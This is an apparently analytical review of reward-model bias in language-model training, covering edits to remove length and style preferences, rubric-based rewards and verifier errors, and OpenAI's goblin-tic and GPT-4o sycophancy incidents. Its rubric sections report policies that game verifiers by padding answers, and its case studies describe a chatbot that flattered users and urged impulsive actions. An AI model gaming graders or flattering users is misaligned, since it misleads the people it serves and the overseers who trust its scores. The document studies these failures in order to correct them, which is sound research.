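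To measure style preferences, the researchers calculated how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but all five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The data are observational, so this text may have scored higher simply because it was better.

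A further test measured how well a linear classifier could recognise each attribute from *h* before and after one direction was removed. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five reward models. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random example with the attribute above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Attribute | AUC before removal | AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
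| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position in a list | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreeing with a wrong user rather than a right one | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Style of a particular language model | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

Fein and colleagues take these results as independent support for their division. The agreement row fits, because the classifier could barely distinguish good agreement from bad even before any removal. But style looks much like position. The classifier recognizes both moderately well at first, and one removal eliminates most of that ability. Fein and colleagues argue that a single edit can't remove style preferences, but they don't report trying one. The case for placing style in the resistant group is therefore weaker.

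### Fixing individual neurons

Shinoda and colleagues intervene on single neurons throughout the network instead of on a direction at its end. They target the five surface features they had counted in answers, such as length and bold text. Across 500 RewardBench examples, they correlated each neuron's activity after the last token with each feature, and selected the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. When the reward model scores a new answer, their method sets each of these neurons to its median value. The neurons then have the same activity for every answer, so differences in them can't affect which answer scores higher.

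The method changes about 21,000 of GRM's 1.2 million neurons and 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million. In the autumn leaves example, it reverses FsfairX's ranking, so the true answer scores higher (−3.0625) than the false one (−3.1250). The benchmark changes are much smaller. On RewardBench pairs where the better answer was shorter, FsfairX's accuracy rose by 0.09 percentage points, compared with about seven for the simple length penalty.

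Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids the usual trade-off, in which accuracy falls where the better answer is also the longer one. For FsfairX, this may be mainly because the method changes so little. The trade-off can be large. Another correction they tested, which estimates the typical score at each length and subtracts it, raised FsfairX's hard accuracy on RM-Bench from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered its easy accuracy from 88.4% to 59.6%, leaving the overall average unchanged at 71.3%.

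Edited reward models can also label answers for DPO training. Llama 3 8B policies trained this way won slightly more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 than policies trained with the unedited models. The win rate rose from 47.5% to 50.1% with GRM and from 49.7% to 51.2% with FsfairX. Answer length stayed about the same, so shorter answers don't explain these gains.

### Choosing edits for a new data set

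Both methods require a developer to choose the bias in advance. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prepares edits for seven attributes and then selects among them for each new data set. The attributes are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

BiasReducer first learns to recognise the attributes. It takes the difference in *h* between the chosen and rejected answers in about 54,000 preference pairs and trains an encoder to describe each difference with a short list of numbers, including one for each attribute. The number for length, for instance, must follow natural differences in word count and must move in the right direction when a language model lengthens or shortens an answer. An extra number captures changes common to all rewrites, so that they don't count as part of any attribute.

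The second step prepares an edit for each attribute. BiasReducer calculates *C*, the covariance between *h* and the attribute's number over the source answers, and changes only the weights of the final layer:

$$w_{\text{edited}} = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

At λ = 1, the edited score has no linear correlation with the attribute's value on the source data. At λ = 1.5, the relation is half as strong as it was originally and has the opposite sign, so a preference for length becomes a penalty. For each attribute, BiasReducer uses the λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out source pairs by more than two percentage points.

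For a new data set, BiasReducer needs the answers and their original scores but no preference labels. It ranks the attributes twice, by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then adds the two ranks. One version applies the best-ranked edit, and the other combines up to four edits.

Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on the hard cells of RM-Bench, the seven surface tests in JudgeBiasBench, and a new set called Arena-StyleConflict. The table shows accuracy before and after combined edits.

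| Reward model | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen 1.7B) | 60.0% → 66.9% | 22.9% → 39.7% | 73.9% → 75.6% |
| GRM-3B | 48.9% → 54.1% | 36.2% → 43.6% | 70.1% → 78.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% → 55.4% | 20.3% → 56.1% | 63.2% → 76.6% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% → 63.9% | 50.7% → 69.6% | 57.8% → 63.7% |
| GRM-8B | 50.9% → 63.9% | 34.1% → 45.2% | 70.1% → 74.7% |
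| Average gain | 8.3 points | 18.0 points | 6.9 points |

Further training with a version of RRM gave smaller average gains of 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points.

Arena-StyleConflict contains 1,000 pairs of real chatbot answers in which one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other, has at least as much markdown, and lost the human vote. Before editing, two of the models agreed with voters less than a quarter of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. After editing, average agreement was 50.8%, and three models remained below 50%. The edits made most of these models rely less on a misleading cue but did not make them good judges of the pairs.

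A rule that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on Arena-StyleConflict, so an overcorrected model can score well on it. The other two benchmarks have the same weakness. Such results can mislead, as the length correction for FsfairX shows: it raised hard accuracy by 30 points without changing the overall average. BiasReducer's limit on lost source accuracy guards against overcorrection, but scores on the easy cells of RM-Bench would test for it more directly.

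Policy training gives better evidence that the edits weren't simply excessive. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and a Llama model, with the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged their answers to 100 prompts. Training with the original reward model lengthened Qwen3-4B's answers from an average of 274 words to 331, and Claude found 74% of them needlessly long, up from 53%. With the edited reward model, the answers averaged 285 words and Claude found 58% needlessly long. Their quality was also slightly higher than with the original (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29). The Llama model's answers were equally good with either reward model, but less verbose and flattering with the edited one.

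### Following the score through an answer

These edits show which internal features affect a score, but not which words in an answer raised or lowered it. A reward model can produce a number after every token, but standard training uses only the last, and the earlier numbers are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains them to predict the final score from the part of the answer seen so far:

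$$r(x, y_{0..k}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) \mid x, y_{0..k}\big]$$

Two extra penalties in the training loss approximately achieve this. One compares each intermediate score with the final score, and the other with the score after the next token. In a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy halfway through the answers rose from 51.1% to 84.7%, while accuracy at the end stayed at about 92.5%.

Nikulkov illustrates the result with a list of Fibonacci numbers that has 10 where 8 should be. The score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as correct ones follow. A reader could look for a jump at a heading or an apology in the same way. However, each score predicts the final score and doesn't measure the quality of the text so far. If a cheerful opening usually leads to bold text, a reward model that favours bold text may raise its score at the opening and barely change it when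 the bold text arrives.

### Are surface and content stored apart?

The arithmetic test gives the best evidence that reward models handle length and correctness at least partly separately. For the four newer models, removing the length direction changed accuracy on short solutions by less than one point and raised accuracy on long solutions by 2 to 19 points. The models could therefore stop penalising length without losing their ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Shinoda and colleagues also report that most of the neurons they identified lie in the network's early layers, as one might expect if the network processes simple properties of the text before its meaning.

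However, an edit can succeed even when the direction it removes also encodes content. Suppose *h* has two numbers, the first for content and the second for length, and the score equals the first. If longer answers differ only in the second number, the length direction is (0, 1), and removing it doesn't change the content number. If longer answers also tend to have better content, the direction might be (0.6, 0.8). For two equally long answers that differ by one point in content, removing this direction reduces the better answer's lead from 1 to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The better answer still scores higher, so a test of accuracy on such pairs would not detect the smaller lead.

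Removing the position directions from the Skywork model built on Qwen 8B also cut the average gap between chosen and rejected answers on RewardBench 2, from 10.68 to 6.94 points, while accuracy went from 85.4% to 85.3%. Fein and colleagues interpret such narrowing as a sign that the edits remove spurious influences. The directions probably carried some information about quality as well, because the position of an option in a list can hardly account for a third of the gap on general prompts. In reinforcement learning, shrinking every gap in that proportion would have the same effect as raising β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, by about half.

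BiasReducer's results also suggest that surface features and content overlap. Its encoder has a matching decoder with a specific direction for each attribute. Editing along those directions improved the three benchmarks by only about half a point each, while single edits along the covariance directions improved them by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. A covariance direction includes everything that varies with the attribute in ordinary answers, which can include quality. The attribute names are also imprecise. For the Skywork model built on Qwen 1.7B, BiasReducer ranked sycophancy first on RM-Bench-Hard, and the sycophancy edit alone raised accuracy by 4.4 points, although the benchmark varies length and markdown rather than flattery.

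## Scoring each criterion separately

Developers can collect separate judgements, such as whether an answer is correct, complete and concise, and combine them by a rule they choose. Verbosity is then scored on its own, and developers decide how much it counts. This keeps style separate from correctness only if the judgement of correctness doesn't itself depend on style and the rule doesn't let several small merits outweigh an error.

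### Ratings for several attributes

For the HelpSteer2 data set, people rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to predict these ratings. Such a model works like an ordinary scalar reward model but has five outputs, and training minimises the squared difference between each output and the human rating. A developer who wants a single score can take a weighted sum of the outputs, with a zero or negative weight for verbosity if desired.

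The researchers compared this design with a model trained only on the helpfulness ratings. The five-attribute model scored 92.4% on RewardBench and the helpfulness model scored 93.0%, although the five-attribute model did slightly better on the Chat Hard category. RewardBench doesn't vary style independently of quality, so neither result shows whether separate ratings keep style from affecting the scores. Helpfulness is also a broad judgement. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the annotators' overall preference, so the helpfulness ratings probably reflect much of the same taste for length and layout.

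ArmoRM, which showed almost no reward for length in Reber and colleagues' small double-rewrite sample, has 19 outputs of this kind. A small network reads the prompt and sets their weights, so safety can count for more when a request is dangerous. ArmoRM also adjusts each output for verbosity:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

Its developers set each λ<sub>i</sub> so that the adjusted output no longer correlates with the verbosity output on a reference set of answers. Like ODIN's two heads, this removes a correlation whatever its cause, so it also removes credit that longer answers received for being more complete. The framework of Lamparth and colleagues implies that the correlation can return when a policy is trained on the adjusted score, because the policy's answers will differ from those in the reference set.

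*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists ArmoRM at 67.7% on RM-Bench, a test designed to catch style bias, and a Skywork model with a single output at 67.3%. The two models differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ArmoRM's extra outputs. Still, even with 19 ratings and a verbosity correction, ArmoRM scored only slightly higher than an ordinary scalar model.

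### Whether reward models represent the attributes

A reward model trained only on overall choices may still represent these attributes internally. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) test this with a benchmark called MRMBench. They freeze a reward model and train a linear classifier to predict one attribute from the model's representation of the answer. The benchmark's easy version has two labels per attribute, such as "correct" and "incorrect", and the hard version adds a third label between them.

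The table compares two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One is a baseline trained on open-source preference data, and the other is GPM, a published model trained on a large amount of preference data.

| Attribute | Baseline, two labels | GPM, two labels | Baseline, three labels | GPM, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4% | 90.9% | 75.6% | 87.3% |
| Helpfulness | 66.3% | 71.1% | 64.1% | 71.8% |
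| Correctness | 69.4% | 72.6% | 46.5% | 51.5% |
| Coherence | 67.0% | 69.9% | 67.6% | 68.6% |
| Complexity | 89.1% | 91.1% | 56.1% | 59.6% |
| Verbosity | 79.1% | 82.2% | 61.9% | 63.0% |

Harmlessness was much easier to read from GPM's representation than from the baseline's, but correctness was only slightly easier. If we take the results at face value, GPM's representation also contains more information about how wordy an answer is than about whether it is correct.

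This comparison between attributes is unreliable. Five of the reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity with two labels, and three scored 82.2% on verbosity. Identical scores from such different models suggest that the classifiers gave every answer the most common label. Comparisons along a row are therefore more reliable than comparisons between rows. Some classifiers also seem to have failed to train. For RM-Mistral-7B, accuracy on correctness was 74.5% with two labels, the joint highest, but 28.2% with three, which is below random guessing.

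No reward model ranked near the top on every attribute. Wang, Huo and colleagues also trained policies with ten reward models and found correlations above 0.8 between MRMBench accuracy and the policies' win rates. But the ten differed only in the amount of training data and the starting language model, so almost any measure that improves with more data would have predicted the win rates. A classifier may also be able to predict correctness from the representation even if the final layer doesn't use that information.

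### Writing, judging and combining a rubric

A rubric is a list of written criteria for one prompt, such as "states that yeast gives off carbon dioxide". A language model called the *verifier* reads an answer and marks each criterion as met or not met.

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, but language models now write most rubrics used in training. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains a language model to write them. A rubric earns 1 point if it ranks two answers in the same order as a human labeler did and loses 1 if it doesn't. When the successful rubrics average at least five criteria, the shortest of them earns 1.1 instead. But if labelers preferred longer answers, a rubric that requires many separate items earns as much as one that identifies the better content.

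The usual way to combine the verdicts is a weighted sum. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where *g*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the verifier finds that criterion *k* holds and 0 otherwise. Negative weights belong to faults, so an answer earns credit by avoiding them.

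Answers that meet different criteria can get the same total. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) replace the weighted sum with a method from educational testing. Each criterion has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, and an answer of quality *z* meets it with probability Φ(*a*(*z* − *b*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of *z* that best explains all the verdicts, given a prior that favours average quality. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, this raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over the weighted sum.

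The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one shared quality, so it separates them less than a rubric was meant to. If longer answers meet most criteria more often, *z* could partly measure length.

### One error against several small merits

Suppose a rubric for "What is the capital of Australia?" has five criteria, and the verifier checks only whether the answer contains what each one requires.

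| Criterion | Weight | "Canberra" | Padded answer that names Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right city | 4 | met | not met |
| Explains why the city became the capital | 2 | not met | met |
| Mentions Parliament | 2 | not met | met |
| Describes where the city is | 1 | not met | met |
| Has a clear layout | 1 | not met | met |
| Weighted score | | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The weighted sum ranks the wrong answer first, even though correctness has the largest weight. A rule that ranks by correctness and uses the other criteria only to break ties puts "Canberra" first. A weighted sum can match that rule only if correctness weighs more than all the other criteria combined, which here means more than 6, and each criterion added to the rubric raises that threshold.

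Checking correctness first has drawbacks too. One mistaken verdict on correctness decides the ranking, even when the other criteria clearly favor the other answer. A policy rewarded only for avoiding errors can also score well by saying very little. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes this problem for a reward that checks only whether an answer's claims have support, and adds rubric credit to encourage fuller answers. In its additive version, an answer keeps that credit even when it fails the support check, so the Sydney problem can return.

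### An ordered rule for legal answers

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, use an ordered rule to label training pairs. Four language models answered 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, using ten retrieved passages each time. When the passages include the one that answers the question, the rule compares two answers on these points in turn, and the first difference decides:

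1. behaviour, where an attempt beats a refusal
2. faithfulness to the passages
3. correctness, judged against an expert's reference answer
4. completeness.

When the supporting passage is missing, only behaviour counts, and a refusal beats an attempt.

Under this rule, extra detail can't make up for losing on correctness. Correctness itself comes third, after behaviour and faithfulness, so a faithful answer with the wrong legal conclusion ranks above a correct one that the passages don't support. If the supporting passage is present, even an unfaithful, wrong answer ranks above a refusal. Behaviour decided 957 of the 1,220 pairs, faithfulness 169, correctness 56 and completeness 38.

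The ordering also left a strong length pattern in the data. When the supporting passage was present, the winning attempts averaged 94 tokens and the losing refusals averaged 11. When it was missing, the winning refusals averaged 12 tokens and the losing attempts averaged 104. Lengths were balanced only when both responses were attempts, with averages of 77 and 78 tokens.

Training Ministral-8B on these pairs with DPO raised its accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%. When Franzone and colleagues rewrote refusals and losing answers to even out the lengths, accuracy reached 81.8%. They also rewrote the test pairs, so part of the gain may come from learning the wording of the rewrites. The trained model also returns a single score. It must learn the order of the four points from examples, and nothing enforces that order on a new answer.

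### Checking an answer against a reference

The Canberra rubric and the legal rule both require judging whether an answer is correct. When a reference answer exists, a program can compare the answer with it, but exact matching rejects "The capital is Canberra" if the reference is "Canberra", and searching for the reference inside the answer accepts "Sydney, not Canberra". Developers therefore give a language model the question, the reference and the answer, and ask whether the answer makes the same claim as the reference. This model should ignore differences in wording but must detect a missing condition or a contradiction.

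Franzone and colleagues had four language models judge 1,139 attempted answers in this way. Pairs of judges agreed on correctness 94.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% expected by chance. This agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because judges can make the same mistake and no legal expert checked the verdicts.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured verifiers' errors on a closely related task, deciding whether an answer meets a rubric criterion. They compared the verifiers' verdicts with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The figures are shares of all verdicts.

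| Verifier | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly rejected, medicine | Wrongly credited, science | Wrongly rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

"Wrongly" here means contrary to the panel, which can also make mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.1 against science experts' verdicts on macro-F1, a measure that gives passes and failures equal weight, and the three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3.

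All four verifiers wrongly credited criteria more often than they wrongly rejected them. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from policy training. In 36.0% of cases, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion. In 34.6% it treated something unstated as stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or an answer that only matched the topic. In the bread example, a verifier making the last kind of error might accept "yeast makes the dough ferment" in place of the statement about carbon dioxide.

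Training a policy makes these mistakes more common. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tracked the criteria that the verifier newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the weighted share of these criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A verifier's error rate on ordinary answers therefore understates the problem, because training reinforces the answers that the verifier wrongly credits.

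### Rubrics that favour longer answers

Even a perfect verifier can reward padding if the rubric gives points for it. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Only 8.6% went to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. Many of the presence criteria reward a specific true statement, but an answer can include that statement among a list of false ones and lose almost no points.

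During training with the stronger verifier, the medical answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The share of presence criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The panel then compared answers from before and after training on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without. On the 432 prompts where both comparisons produced a winner, the panel preferred the trained policy 86% of the time with the rubric, but preferred the original model 82% of the time without it. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7.

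| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The loss of conciseness is large and consistent with the longer answers. The fall in factual correctness is less clear, because the judges were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them (a correlation of −0.008). With the rubric, the panel passed slightly more answers on criteria that require the absence of errors, 39.1% compared with 36.2%. The trained policy may make more false claims per answer without being less accurate per claim.

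On HealthBench prompts, the same policy's answers grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Judging without a rubric, the panel preferred the original model in only 57% of decided comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but the policy never trained on those rubrics, so the rubrics can't explain its shorter answers. The kind of question is a more likely reason.

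*ConRub-Med* (2026) tests a remedy in medical question answering, which is to give incorrect content negative credit instead of none. In the Canberra example, the Sydney answer would lose 4 points for the wrong city and score 0.2, below the short correct answer. Policies trained with ordinary met-or-not-met scoring earned higher training rewards, but in a matched comparison they averaged 49.26 on medical tests, while policies trained with negative credit averaged 51.51. The full method also produced the shortest answers of the variants compared.

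Other developers add a direct penalty on length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers grew without limit when the researchers removed the length penalty from their rubric-based reward. When they rewarded only the outcome, answers shrank almost to nothing. Whether answers grow during reinforcement learning therefore depends on which reward is used.

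### One impression behind several verdicts

Separate criteria help only if the judge assesses each one independently. A person who likes an answer overall may rate it higher on every attribute, which psychologists call the halo effect. A language model could do the same, scoring an answer higher on correctness as well as style because it has a confident tone or a neat layout.

Verdicts on different criteria tend to agree. When Yazdani and colleagues predicted whether an answer met one criterion from its verdicts on the others, the average AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A halo effect would produce this result, but so would good answers that deserve credit on several criteria, or long answers that cover more of them.

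The way developers request verdicts may affect the results. Mahmoud and colleagues' verifiers mark the whole rubric in one response, where an early verdict can influence later ones. Franzone and colleagues prevent that by using a separate request for each attribute, but every request still includes the answer's tone and layout. Researchers could test the influence of style more directly with a counterfactual pair, two versions of an answer that differ only in layout. If the verdict on correctness differed between them, style would have affected a criterion meant to exclude it.

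## Cases from deployed chatbots

OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which a preference in its reward signals affected ChatGPT's replies to users. In one, the chatbot began using metaphors about goblins, and in the other it flattered people. Both times, OpenAI explained the problem after users had discussed it in public. The accounts show that such preferences can get past a large developer's tests, but not how often this happens, because developers choose which cases to publish and users may never notice the others.

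### Goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting frequencies, so readers can't tell from these figures how many answers contained the words. The level didn't seem alarming at the time.

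OpenAI found the source after GPT-5.4, which used the words even more. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, came with an instruction to use language playfully and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

This concentration doesn't prove that a reward was responsible. The instruction itself encouraged playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more often about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore took answers the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the answers with creature words higher in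 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI checked.

Comparing answers to the same task controls for subject matter, but the answers could still differ in other ways. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Scoring the same answer again with "goblin" replaced by a plainer word would show whether the word itself raised the score, but OpenAI reports no such test.

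OpenAI also doesn't report the size of the score difference or the number of data sets. The smallest number of data sets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. If each data set were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of the 21 would favour creature words only about 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The score difference may have been small, but even a small difference can make a rare word common, because a policy's preference for an answer grows exponentially with its reward.

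OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instruction during training. For example, if goblins went from appearing in 1% of Nerdy answers to 3%, they might go from 0.01% to about 0.03% of other answers. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so a training step that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after others. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. The parallel rise fits this explanation, but only a training run without the Nerdy reward could rule out another cause that affected both kinds of answer.

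The habit could also spread through fine-tuning on example answers. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of them mention goblins.
2. The policy mentions goblins more often.
3. Developers use some of the policy's answers as fine-tuning examples.
4. The model trained on those examples mentions goblins even more readily.

From the third step on, the habit no longer depends on the reward, because fine-tuning teaches the model to copy whatever the examples contain. If developers remove the reward, the examples they have already collected still contain goblins.

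GPT-5.5 used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired that personality in March 2026. It also removed the faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI found many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics. Most mentions of frogs, however, were legitimate. A filter that deletes every example containing a suspect word would also remove legitimate uses, since whether an animal is out of place depends on the prompt.

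As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction suppresses the words without retraining the model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026) reports that users had already noticed the model calling software bugs gremlins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) suggests that public discussion of the instruction prompted OpenAI to offer an explanation.

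*The goblins are the paperclips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a narrow reward can spread a surface habit into unrelated contexts even in a model that is not especially capable. The goblin case supports this. The post also claims that earlier evidence was mostly theoretical or came from toy environments. This is only partly right, because Shen and colleagues and Bu and colleagues had already trained language models whose answers grew longer under a standard reward model. The newer evidence is of habits spreading to prompts on which the reward was never used.

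Goblins were also unusually easy to detect. They are irrelevant to most answers, so readers notice them and a program can count them. If headings or confident openings had become more common in the same proportion, many users would not have found it strange.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

The goblin metaphors were mostly a harmless matter of taste. A year earlier, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, had caused a more serious problem. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that when one user jokingly proposed a soggy cereal café,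 ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Unlike preference pairs, these ratings each apply to a single answer, and they usually come from the person the answer flatters or contradicts. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

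A small change in weights can reverse a ranking even when the underlying scores stay the same. Suppose a frank answer scores 2 on the primary signal and 0 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 1 and 2. With 30% of the weight on user feedback, the frank answer wins by 1.4 to 1.3. With 40%, the flattering answer wins by 1.4 to 1.2.

OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI gives no figures for how much each contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times, report a similar conclusion, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Their article describes OpenAI's own investigation and doesn't independently test the cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*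 (2026) points out that, in sycophancy research more generally, it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or their interaction makes a policy more agreeable.

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release. In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | generally good, but no deployment test tracked sycophancy |
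| A/B test | thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | users appeared to like the update |
| Hands-on testing | expert testers' impressions | some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |

The offline evaluations missed the problem because none of them measured it. The A/B test measured users' reactions to the new behaviour, but it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. If users give more thumbs-up ratings to flattering answers, training on those ratings produces more flattery, which then appears as an improvement in the A/B test. Only the expert testers offered a different kind of evidence, and OpenAI released the update despite their doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

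OpenAI describes a vaguer warning than Hill and Valentino-DeVries do. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users, and that three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests.

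OpenAI changed the chatbot's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. Neither statement specifies whether OpenAI removed the thumbs signal.

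Restoring the earlier version didn't fully solve the problem. That version, from March, was one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in math, science and coding. GPT-5, released in August, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

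### Why more user feedback would not help

Users' preference for agreement extends beyond one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied it in three experiments with 2,405 participants in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The disputes came from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

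The table shows the estimated effects of the sycophantic replies on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, varying stated source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

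People rated the agreeable replies higher, although those replies made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They also trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were more inclined to return to it. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

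The study compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral reply, so the results don't show how much of each effect came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have deserved the support. The imagined disputes avoid this problem to the extent that the Reddit verdicts were fair. All the participants lived in the United States, and the study measured intentions, not whether anyone later repaired a relationship.

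The first experiment also separated tone from content. Whether replies sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like made no significant difference to people's belief that they were right or their willingness to make amends. The harm came from the approval, so making a chatbot sound less effusive would not be enough if it still approved of the same actions.

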